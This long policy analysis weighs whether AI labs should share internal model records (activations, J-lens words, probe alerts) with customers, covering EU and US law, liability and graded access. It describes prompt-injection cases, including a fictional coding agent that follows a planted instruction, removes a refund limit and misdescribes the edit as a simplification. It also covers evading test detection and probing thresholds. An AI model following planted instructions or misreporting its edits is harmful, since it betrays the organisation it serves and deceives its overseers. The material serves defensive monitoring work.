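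The European Commission's text of *Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires "the automatic recording of events (logs)" that are relevant to spotting risks or monitoring the system in use. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, the logs must at least show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who checked the result. All of this information comes from outside the model. For other systems, the Act doesn't specify what data to record, according to a guide from the aai-institute.

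A lawyer could argue that an alert for prompt injection is an event relevant to spotting a risk. The activations for every token are harder to classify as events, because they are part of the model's ordinary working. Article 12 also requires only as much traceability as suits the system's purpose. If it required activations, nobody could lawfully build a high-risk system on a closed model unless the lab supplied them. Lawmakers would presumably have mentioned such a large consequence.

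Nobody seems to have argued publicly that Article 12 covers activations. Asimov's Addendum argues in *OpenAI's Telemetry* that regulators should make more use of the records AI companies already keep, including logs of which content filters fired and why. Alerts based on activations would fit that description. But the post is about ordinary usage records, and it proposes sharing them with regulators and auditors, not customers.

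Articles 19 and 26 apply only to logs under a company's control, so a bank has no duty to keep activations that exist only on a lab's servers. If the lab sent the bank a record of them, the bank would control that copy and might have to keep it for six months, assuming it counted as a log.

### What must a lab give companies that build on its model?

*Article 13* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system’s output and use it appropriately". *Recital 72* adds that deployers should be able to understand how the system works. Interpretability tools could help engineers meet this duty, and aai-institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* recommends explainability techniques for it. But most of Article 13 covers what an instruction manual must contain. A provider that relied on probe alerts for human oversight would have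 to describe them in the manual, but it could choose another method of oversight.

Article 25 is more useful to a customer because it covers suppliers. The provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its AI model must sign an agreement specifying the information, "technical access" and other help the provider needs to comply. A bank could cite this in negotiations with a lab. The lab could reply that ordinary logs are enough to comply, and that the agreement only has to reflect the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Probes fit that description better than the J-lens, which is much newer.

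Another part of Article 25 applies when a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider must disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give "targeted technical access, including for testing and validation". That could mean a few weeks of access to probe scores before launch rather than a permanent feed. A lab can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

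The Omnibus made breaches of these duties punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Once Article 25 applies, labs will therefore have to take requests under it more seriously, even if they can refuse to supply activations.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act already requires labs to document their general-purpose models for companies that build on them. Under Annex XII, this documentation must include the model's architecture and number of parameters, but not a running record of its activations. These companies are therefore already supposed to receive some of the information that an internal record might leak. However, Article 53 also protects trade secrets, so a lab could contest how much detail it must provide.

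Regulators have stronger powers than customers do. The EU's AI Office can order companies to provide access and explanations and to retain data. These powers cover the systems it supervises, including those that a lab builds on its own model, and an investigator could use them to ask for activations. Customers would not get a copy through an investigation, because the AI Office may use what it collects only to apply the AI Act, and Article 78 requires it to protect trade secrets.

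### Explaining a decision when the method is secret

The Court of Justice of the European Union's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) limits how far companies can use trade secrets to avoid explaining automated decisions. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet later gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good, but refused to explain further, saying its method was a trade secret.

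The Court held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitled her to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. This right covers fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. She had to be able to understand the explanation, so a complex formula or a description of every step would not satisfy the requirement. It might be enough to tell her how different personal data would have changed the result.

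A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied access when a trade secret was at stake. Mondaq expects further questions about when and how companies should consult the authority.

The ruling doesn't help a business demand activations from a lab, because the right belongs to the person affected by the decision. Raw activations wouldn't satisfy that person's right either, since thousands of unexplained numbers are even harder to understand than a formula. A bank could learn how different data would change an agent's decision by running the agent several times with different incomes, without seeing the model's internal state.

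The words "actually applied" somewhat support the case for internal records. A bank might pass on an agent's written reasons for refusing a loan when the refusal was actually based on something else. The bank would then have given the applicant a misleading account, as Dun & Bradstreet did. J-lens words or probe scores might help the bank notice the discrepancy. But the Court was considering credit scoring, and no court is known to have applied its words to a language model's activations.

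The judgment also quotes the EU's definition of a trade secret. The information must be secret, have commercial value because it is secret, and have an owner who takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A lab could therefore send probe scores to selected customers under a confidentiality agreement without necessarily losing trade secret protection. Full J-lens scores would be a greater risk, because customers could use them to work out parts of the model. The lab's contract would need to prohibit that explicitly.

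### What do US bank regulators expect?

Banks are among the customers most likely to ask for internal records, and for years they could cite SR 11-7, regulatory guidance published in 2011. Under it, regulators expected banks to validate the models they bought from vendors. If a vendor withheld its code, banks were to rely more on other checks, such as varying the inputs and comparing the results with those of other models.

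US regulators withdrew SR 11-7, their guidance on model risk management for banks, on 17 April 2026, as Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) explains. Its replacement, the Federal Reserve's *SR 26-2* (2026), is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC, which regulates national banks, says in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the new guidance covers validation of vendors' products but excludes generative and agentic AI, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving".

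The new guidance therefore sets no specific expectations for a bank that runs an agent on a closed model. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell says that regulators have streamlined their validation expectations for the vendor models that the guidance covers. The guidance is also unenforceable, and the OCC says that failing to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism.

A bank can't tell a lab that this guidance requires J-lens scores or even alerts. It can still negotiate for them, and the largest US banks have some influence because they helped Anthropic develop Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The agencies also planned to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including AI agents. Banks could respond by explaining which records they need from labs.

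### Guesses about people

Suppose a woman asks a pharmacy's AI agent whether she can take a medicine with her vitamins, and the J-lens lists "pregnant", though neither she nor the agent has mentioned pregnancy. If the pharmacy's log links that word to her account, the pharmacy may now hold health data about her.

EU law would probably treat the word as her personal data. In Dun & Bradstreet, the Court noted that data a company generates about a person can fall under the GDPR, and said the woman in that case could seek access to her credit profile. In a Lithuanian case in 2022, it ruled that information can count as sensitive if it indirectly reveals a person's sexual orientation. The pharmacy might therefore need a specific legal basis for keeping the word, and might have to show it to the woman it describes if she asked for her data.

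The word might also be wrong. The J-lens lists associated concepts too, so "pregnant" may appear only because many questions about vitamins come from pregnant women. People can have inaccurate data corrected, but it is unclear how that right would apply here, because "pregnant" could be false about the woman and still be an accurate record of what the J-lens listed.

The privacy risk depends on the form of the record. A prompt injection alert or a probe score reveals little about the end user. J-lens words and prose descriptions can reveal a lot, and the descriptions may include invented details. A company can't safely treat raw activations as anonymous, because someone may be able to recover the original text from them.

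If the pharmacy sends the log to a security firm such as Mitiga, the pharmacy would usually be the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data. The lab and the security firm would be processors, which act on the pharmacy's instructions. The GDPR requires a contract with each processor covering matters such as security and deletion. A security firm that used one customer's records to improve its product for others might also become a controller, and would then need its own legal basis.

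Customers might also want to check the record for bias, such as whether "Muslim" appears in the J-lens while an agent assesses a loan application. Article 4a of the AI Act, which the Omnibus added, lets companies use sensitive data to find and correct bias if they strictly need to. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, would not work. They must not share the sensitive data with any other party, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias. A bank could probably run such a check itself, but it would struggle to rely on Article 4a to send the J-lens words to a security vendor. Testing the agent on made-up loan applications would avoid much of the problem.

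### Keeping, deleting and disclosing the record

The GDPR lets companies keep personal data only for as long as they need it. The AI Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs, unless data protection law provides otherwise. A company could keep alerts for a year to study trends, but delete J-lens words after a few days unless it was investigating an incident. The lab could make this easier by sending alerts and J-lens words separately.

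If the woman asked the pharmacy to delete her data, the pharmacy would have to delete every copy. Deleting the conversation but leaving "pregnant" in a security log would keep the most sensitive part. The pharmacy would also have to pass the request to the lab and the security firm if they held copies. The right to deletion has exceptions, including for data a company needs for legal claims.

Under zero data retention, the lab could still provide an internal record by computing probe scores while the agent runs, sending them to the customer and keeping nothing. It couldn't recompute activations later unless the customer had saved the text and sent it back.

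Litigation can override a company's normal deletion schedule. In the United States, a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence, and its opponent can usually demand to see it. In 2025, the court in the *New York Times* copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. A court could presumably make a similar order for records of a model's internal state that a lab or customer already stores.

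If a log lists "fraud" seconds before an agent sent a misleading email, an opponent's lawyer could use it effectively against the company. The company would have to explain that the J-lens produces false positives and that an honest agent's internal state may also include the concept of fraud. US federal courts consider a method's known error rate when deciding whether to admit expert evidence based on it. No error rate has been published for the J-lens, which would be a problem for anyone relying on it in court, including a company trying to show that its agent had been hijacked.

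Companies generally don't have to create new evidence for an opponent, so some legal departments may prefer not to receive a detailed record. It is uncertain whether a court would order a lab to rerun an old conversation and produce the activations.

### Who is responsible for a warning?

No known court decision deals with an ignored warning from a model's activations. Under ordinary negligence principles, liability would depend largely on what the company knew and whether it responded reasonably. Suppose a company receives a prompt-injection alert at 9:02, and its agent emails the customer list to a stranger at 9:20. The alert is evidence that the company had 18 minutes to stop the agent. Without the alert, the company could more plausibly claim it had no reason to suspect anything.

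If a company receives about 1,000 false alerts a day and nine true ones, a court might not expect it to act on every alert immediately. The company would be in a stronger position if it had chosen a sensible threshold, assigned staff to review alerts and recorded their decisions. A full J-lens log would create a different problem, because after an incident somebody could search millions of words and find one that looked like a warning. Alerts make it clearer what the company could have been expected to notice.

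Refusing the record might not protect a company from liability forever. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable after barges sank in a storm. The tugs lacked working radios that could have warned their crews of the weather, and the court said that failing to take a precaution is not reasonable just because the rest of the industry also fails to take it. A customer can't be blamed for lacking a feed that no frontier lab sells. But if labs began offering accurate alerts at little cost, a company that declined them might have to explain why.

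A warning can also trigger specific duties. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, deployers who have reason to think a high-risk system presents a serious risk must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Under the GDPR, a controller normally has 72 hours to report a personal data breach after becoming aware of it. One uncertain probe score probably wouldn't start the 72-hour period, but the company would need to investigate promptly.

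The GDPR places a duty on labs that comes close to part of what Mitiga wants. A processor that becomes aware of a personal data breach must tell the controller without undue delay. If a lab's private detector led its staff to discover that a hijacked agent had leaked a bank's customer data, the lab would have to tell the bank, but it could do so in a short message without revealing any scores. The duty begins only with a breach, so it wouldn't cover an agent that had read a malicious instruction but not yet followed it. It is unclear whether a lab is "aware" of a breach when software has flagged it but no employee has looked.

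Outside these rules, a lab's responsibility for not warning a customer would depend largely on its contract and on local law. A lab that sells alerts may invite customers to rely on them, so the contract should specify how quickly the lab must send an alert, who must review it and who may stop the agent. Without those terms, the lab and the customer could disagree about whether a warning was enough or the lab should also have intervened.

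## Who could receive which form of the record?

A lab has several options between sending every customer raw activations and sending nothing. It could send a less detailed record, keep the record and act on it as the customer instructs, or save it and open it only after an incident. It could also give a bank more than it gives someone who has just opened an account.

### Seven arrangements

The table uses the earlier findings on usefulness, leakage, cost and evasion to rate seven possible arrangements. The ratings are judgements, since no lab has tried most of these arrangements.

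| Arrangement | Usefulness to the customer | What it leaks | Cost to the lab | Help to attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | High, but only for customers with their own researchers | The model's width, and possibly hidden text | Little computation, a lot of storage | The most, since they could train copies of the lab's detectors |
| Top J-lens words | Good for investigations, noisy for automatic rules | The subject of hidden text and some intermediate steps | High if the log covers many layers | Hints about what the model recognised |
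| Scores for named concepts | Good for automatic rules, if the error rates are known | Very little | Very low | Shows how close an attempt came to succeeding |
| Alerts only | Good for a fast response, poor for explaining it | Almost nothing | Very low | Shows whether an attempt failed |
| Blocking by the lab at the customer's threshold | Can stop an action in time, but false alarms stop legitimate work | Almost nothing, unless the customer keeps changing the threshold | Low | A visible block shows that an attempt failed |
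| Screening before the agent gets credentials | Can catch a badly behaved agent early, but not later attacks | Little, if the lab sends a summary | Moderate, and only during tests | Little |
| Sealed record, opened after an incident | None during the incident, potentially high afterwards | Nothing until someone opens it | Mostly storage | None until someone opens it |

Only the lab can block an output in time, but the customer could choose the prompt-injection score above which the lab's servers would hold a request. The customer could set a different threshold for each kind of action, such as 0.9 for reading a file and 0.5 for sending one outside the company. OpenAI already stops some agents automatically, but it decides when to stop them.

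The customer would not receive the score, but could work it out by repeating the same step with different thresholds. If a threshold of 0.5 blocks the step and 0.75 doesn't, the score is between them. Each repeat halves the range, so seven repeats narrow it to 1/128, or less than 0.01. A lab could prevent this by allowing one change of threshold a day, which would rarely inconvenience an honest customer.

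Screening takes place in a test environment, before the agent can touch real systems. Speed doesn't matter there, so the lab could use expensive methods such as natural language autoencoders. The customer would need a lot of tests, though. If an agent misbehaves in a share p of its tasks, the chance that n independent tests all come out clean is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

An agent that misbehaves once in 1,000 tasks on average has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 tests without misbehaving. A company therefore needs roughly 3,000 clean tests to be 95% confident that its agent misbehaves less often than that, assuming the detector never misses. An internal record could show that the agent had recognised the tests as staged, as Claude did in the blackmail test, which would make the clean results weaker evidence. Even an agent that passes every test may later follow malicious instructions on a web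 page.

Labs could create a sealed record with the method they already use for hidden reasoning. The lab would encrypt the activations as the agent ran, send them to the customer and keep the key. The customer would store the file somewhere the agent couldn't reach. Neither side could read the record alone, and the lab couldn't alter the customer's copy after an incident. For the hypothetical model used earlier to estimate costs, one layer's activations for the 20 tokens before each of 500 tool calls would take up about 160 MB.

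The lab would also have to keep the lens and probes for that model, or no one could interpret the numbers when the file was opened. The contract would need to specify who can demand that the lab open the file. Otherwise, a lab whose model had caused the damage could refuse.

### The case for graded access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for letting outsiders see inside closed models. It distinguishes several levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as activations, and white-box access covers everything, including the weights. Receiving most of the records Mitiga wants would count as grey-box access.

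Their main argument is that an auditor who sees only outputs can find failures but can't show that there are none. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model flatters users by agreeing with their politics. If tests found no examples of flattery, that would be weaker evidence that the model doesn't adapt its answers to users' politics than if no classifier could tell from its activations whether a user had said they were conservative or liberal.

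Casper and colleagues think labs can let auditors examine their models' internals without losing control of the models. Auditors could run their analyses on the lab's servers without being able to copy the weights, or work in a secure room at the lab under a confidentiality agreement. They point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites. They also warn that protecting the weights isn't enough, because other information can sometimes be used to reconstruct them. For cases where a lab objects to a request, they suggest a process for settling the dispute.

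One proposal for auditors would also suit customers. Auditors would write their tests using a mock model, then submit them for the lab to run on the real one. Similarly, a bank could send a lab labelled examples from its own tools, and the lab would train a probe on them and return only the scores. The bank would get a detector fitted to its own agents without handling any activations. The fit matters because probes transfer poorly to new tools.

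*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) used a review of published research and interviews with twelve AI researchers to identify what access researchers need. It recommends giving each project the minimum access it requires. More trusted researchers, perhaps those who had signed confidentiality agreements, could get more sensitive access, and a board independent of the lab's own research could decide who qualifies. The interviewees disagreed about whether outsiders could study a model's internals without learning its architecture. One thought a lab could provide maps of what happens where in the model while hiding the numbers, but another thought any such tool would reveal the sizes of the model's components.

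*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum an audit needs, that it carries fewer risks than deeper access, and that its results reflect how the system behaves in practice. The paper leaves open when auditors need more than black-box access.

All three works are about auditors and researchers, who usually study a model for a limited time and under supervision. A customer would receive its record continuously and keep it on its own systems, so the risk of a leak is greater. The principle of minimum access still applies. For example, an employee deciding whether to release a suspicious upload needs a score and the upload, and thousands of activations would not help.

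### Matching the record to the recipient

The next table suggests who could reasonably receive each form of the record. "Vetted" means the lab has checked who the customer is, how they will store the record, and whether they have an interest in copying the model.

| Arrangement | Every customer | Vetted customers | Security vendors | Outside auditors | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | No | No | No | On the lab's servers | During an investigation |
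| Top J-lens words | No | Short lists from middle layers, for investigations | Only inside the customer's systems | Yes | During an investigation |
| Scores for named concepts | No | Yes | With the customer's permission | Yes | Error rates, and scores on request |
| Alerts only | Yes | Yes | With the customer's permission | Yes, to check their accuracy | Totals, and details on request |
| Blocking by the lab | A few preset levels | Any threshold | Could manage the settings for the customer | Could test it | No need |
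| Screening | A short report | A detailed report | With the customer's permission | Could run or check the tests | On request |
| Sealed record | No | Yes | Could store it | Could open and examine it | Could require the lab to open it |

Labs already vet some customers for cybersecurity work. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, for example, checks users before letting them do security work that its safeguards might otherwise block. A lab with such a programme already has a list of customers it has identified, but the programme is designed to find out whether they will misuse the model. Before sharing internal records, the lab also needs to know whether they will copy the model or lose the records. A bank with an excellent reputation could pass the cybersecurity check and still store the records carelessly.

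Giving records to security vendors requires particular care because they serve many customers, who may use models from several labs. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators could unintentionally carry what they learn at one lab to another. The paper recommends safeguards from other industries, such as temporary accounts that expire automatically and access limited to what each person's job requires. A vendor could also analyse the scores inside each customer's own cloud account, so that it never collects them centrally.

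Even evaluators often get little access to models. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for them. They match the lowest, black-box access with minimal information, to what the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls "best practice", and the highest, full access to activations and weights, to what the code calls "more innovative" methods. A lab that gave vetted customers J-lens words would be showing them something many evaluators don't see.

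### What became of the embedded-evaluator pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The results of those promises are the best available evidence of what labs will show to outsiders they have chosen and can supervise.

Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR had started to receive "employee-like access". The six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risk but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can criticise those redactions in public.

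Anthropic also has two lower tiers. In the lowest, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. So Anthropic already grades access, though only for evaluators.

METR can't see customer data, so it couldn't examine what happened inside a particular bank's agent. It could tell all customers how well Anthropic's detectors work, but the bank would still need its own alerts.

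Anthropic also withholds the model's architecture from evaluators. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it says it will generally try to share the architecture when there is a strong enough reason. Raw activations would reveal the model's width, which is part of its architecture, so Anthropic is unlikely to send them to customers when it withholds that information from evaluators in its own offices.

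METR published its first findings under this arrangement on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", so readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. Customers could probably accept the same limits on an audit of alerts, because they mainly need the conclusion, such as the share of attacks that a probe misses.

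OpenAI's pilot gives assessors less, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes it as much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists the assessors as Goodfire and three AI safety organisations, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.

The terms differ between assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, but Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, technical difficulty or intellectual property. (Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but it says these terms come from Apollo's own announcement.)

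Goodfire's role comes closest to an outside party reading a frontier model's activations. Its researchers will analyse OpenAI's models during training, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says that the findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish them. OpenAI is therefore willing to let a specialist company study its models' internals under an agreement and mostly for OpenAI's benefit, which is very different from sending records to customers.

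### Does the cloud precedent hold?

Mitiga says customers have won this kind of argument before. Amazon Web Services (AWS) launched EC2, its service for renting computing power, in 2006. It added CloudTrail, an audit log of activity in customers' accounts, in November 2013 and GuardDuty, which searches such logs for threats, in 2017. By Mitiga's count, businesses ran important systems in the cloud for about seven years without a built-in way to audit them. AWS labelled EC2 a beta until October 2008, so the gap is closer to five years if counted from the end of the beta.

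CloudTrail records who called which AWS function, when, and from what address. It might show, for example, that an employee's account deleted a database at 14:02. These records cover the customer's own actions through publicly documented functions, and they reveal very little about how AWS built its service. A J-lens log, by contrast, would describe the inside of the supplier's product. The closest AI equivalent of CloudTrail is the log of an agent's tool calls, which customers already have.

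The J-lens log is also less reliable than the CloudTrail log, because a J-lens word is only an estimate of what a model represents, while a CloudTrail entry records that a call took place.

GuardDuty is a better precedent for what labs might do. AWS runs the detection and sends customers findings with a severity rating, but it doesn't share its detection models. A lab could likewise run probes and send customers only the findings. Mitiga says that in the cloud "the log comes first, and the controls follow". AI labs may start with the controls instead, as OpenAI has with its misalignment alerts.

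In one respect, customers have a stronger case than they had with AWS. An AI agent makes decisions using the customer's credentials, so a fault inside the model can directly become an unauthorised action in the customer's name, while a fault inside a rented computer is more likely to cause a crash.

Mitiga also compares internal records to process memory, the working data of a running program, which security software on a laptop can inspect. The comparison is technically good, because activations are also temporary working data. But a company can inspect process memory because the program runs on its own machine. To get the same access to an AI agent, the company would have to run the model itself.

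### Reading an open-weight model instead

A company that runs its agent on an open-weight model doesn't need a lab's permission to read the model's activations. It can use free recording tools such as vLLM-Hook, train probes for its own tools, and keep the same model for as long as its detection rules depend on it. But it has to maintain the servers and test the detectors itself, and the best open-weight model may be worse at the job than the best closed one. That difference is more likely to matter for difficult programming than for sorting invoices.

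The other option is to keep the closed agent and run an open-weight model beside it, as Rakuten does to find personal data. The company gives the second model the same text and reads that model's activations. Those activations can show that a web page contains a planted instruction, but they can't show whether the closed agent detected the instruction or is about to follow it.

The side-by-side approach would work better if different models used the same evidence to reach their answers. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, tested this on eleven models, including two versions of GPT and one of Gemini. In the main test, each model read a short passage and answered a yes-or-no question. The researchers measured how strongly it favoured "yes":

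ℓ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

They then removed one sentence at a time and measured the change:

Δℓ = ℓ(full prompt) − ℓ(prompt without the sentence)

A large positive Δℓ means the sentence pushed the model towards "yes". For each pair of models, the researchers calculated r², the share of the variation in one model's numbers that can be predicted from the other's with a straight line. Between open and closed models, the median r² was 0.669 for the answers and 0.404 for the effects of removing sentences. An open model therefore predicted a closed model's answers fairly well, but predicted less well how removing a sentence would change them.

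Some of the difference between those two figures arises because any two models that usually answer correctly will agree on which questions have the answer "yes", which raises the first figure. When Chlenski and colleagues looked separately at questions with the same correct answer, agreement on the answers fell, which removed most of the gap. Agreement on the reasons was still only moderate.

The results were better when one sentence strongly supported the open model's answer. In the third of prompts where this support was greatest, Qwen 2.5 14B was right 82% of the time about which sentence in the passage had most influenced GPT-4o, compared with 47% for the other prompts and 29% by chance. A customer could use this to judge when the open model's explanation is likely to apply to the closed model too. A planted instruction might sometimes have this much influence, but the researchers tested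 classification questions, not agents.

They also couldn't include Claude or GPT-5, which don't provide the probabilities the method needs, and they had no way to compare an open model's activations with a closed model's. Their results for open models suggest that two models can be similar internally and still respond to different evidence. The models' attention patterns, which show how much a model draws on each part of the text, were very similar, with a median r² of 0.904, but one model's attention typically predicted less than 1% of the variation in another's sentence effects.

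### Would customers want it, and would labs want to sell it?

There is little evidence of how many customers would use an internal record. The closest thing to a market test is Ember, which Goodfire launched on 23 December 2024 and described as the first hosted service of its kind. It let developers find sparse autoencoder features in two of Meta's open-weight Llama models, strengthen or weaken them, and build classifiers from them. In one demonstration, a classifier using three features, including "business expansion", identified the sentiment of financial text with 75% accuracy.

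The early users Goodfire named were Rakuten, Apollo Research and Haize Labs, so only one was a large company outside the AI industry. Goodfire reportedly withdrew the hosted interface in February 2026, though this is unconfirmed, and the company does not appear to have explained why. The interface may have sold poorly, or Goodfire may have earned more by working directly with companies, as it did with Rakuten. Ember is also a weak test of what Mitiga wants, because it covered models whose activations customers could already read themselves.

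A lab might still see internal records as a selling point. Banks and hospitals have to justify their choice of supplier, and alerts with independently measured error rates would give them something to show their risk committees. The first lab to offer these records could also shape the format its competitors adopt.

Casper and colleagues argue that labs have strong incentives to limit outside access unless the law requires them to grant it, because outsiders may discover vulnerabilities or careless risk management. Such discoveries could damage a lab's reputation or make it liable. Labs have at least as strong an incentive to limit customers' access, because customers are more likely than auditors to sue.

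Customers could also misread an accurate record. A screenshot showing "murder" in a customer-service agent's internal state would spread quickly, even if the agent had only been discussing a crime novel. A lab could reduce this risk by showing how often each word appears in ordinary sessions. An investigator who knows that "fraud" appears in one in five ordinary banking sessions will give it less weight than a word that appears in one in 50,000. Limiting word lists to trained investigators would also help.

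### A format that survives model updates

Standardizing the field names in the schema Mitiga wants is easy. A record could list the time, the model and its version, the detector and its version, the property it scores, the part of the session it covers, and the score. Keeping scores comparable is harder, because a score of 0.9 may mean something different for a new model with new probes.

Suppose a bank holds any upload that follows a prompt-injection score above 0.9. With the old model, one harmless step in 1,000 scores that high. With the new model and its new probe, one in 100 does. The same rule now gives the bank ten times as many false alarms.

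The lab could avoid this by reporting how unusual each score is. Next to the 0.9, it would state the share of harmless steps that score at least as high. The bank could then set its rule at one in 1,000, and the rule would produce roughly as many false alarms after the update as before. The share of attacks it catches could still change, so the lab should also test every new probe on the same set of attacks and publish the results. Ideally, the lab would use harmless steps from the bank's own traffic for the comparison, since a bank's agents read more about fraud and passwords than most agents do.

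J-lens words are harder to standardise. A word that is two tokens in one model may be a single token in its successor, so "blackmail" could appear in the log for the first time after an update even if the model's behaviour hadn't changed.

Bucknall and Trager recommend that labs keep old versions of their models available so that researchers can finish their work. Customers would also benefit from continued access to old versions, though for a shorter period. If a lab ran the old and new models side by side for a month, a bank could compare the two models' alerts on the same tasks and adjust its thresholds before switching.

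### A bank's coding agent

A fictional bank's coding agents make 2,000 uploads a day to an outside service that hosts the bank's software. The bank can't block these uploads, and its staff can't read them all. While updating a payments program, one agent opens the documentation for a free software package. An attacker has hidden an instruction there telling coding agents to remove the limit on repeated refunds.

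The lab's probe gives the passage a high prompt-injection score. The agent then edits the refund code, describes the change as a simplification and asks to upload it. The bank holds this upload, as it does any upload from a session in which the score passed a threshold. If one harmless upload in 200 comes from such a session, the bank also holds about 10 harmless uploads a day, few enough for a small team to review.

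Each party sees a different part of the incident:

| Stage | The bank | Its security vendor | The lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the package's documentation | The text and the score | An alert with the time and the agent's ID | The activations and the full reasoning |
| The agent asks to upload the code | The changed code and the held request | Notice that the bank's rule has held an upload | The request, but not the bank's rules about refunds |
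| Investigation | The transcript and the findings from the sealed record | Any similar alerts from the bank's other agents | The unsealed activations, with the bank's permission |

Some businesses have good reasons to remove the limit, so the lab may not know that removing it is harmful here. The employee who reviews the upload recognizes the harm and cancels the upload. The vendor has never seen the bank's code, but it notices that two other agents triggered alerts while reading the same package, and the bank checks those agents' work too.

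Scanning uploads for passwords would not have caught this attack, because the agent sent no passwords. A careful human review of every change to the payments program would have caught it, and a bank should probably require one anyway. The score helps most with the many less sensitive programs whose changes nobody has time to read.

The same rule would hold the upload of an agent that had read an article about prompt injection and then done its job properly. The employee would find nothing wrong with the code and release it a few minutes later.

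After the attack, the bank asks the lab to open the sealed record to find out whether the agent recognised the instruction as hostile and followed it anyway. If "injection" and "fake" appear in the record shortly before the edit, the bank has reason to suspect that it did, and may stop using that model for payments. If they don't appear, the agent may have been fooled, or the record may not include the tokens where the agent recognised the attack.
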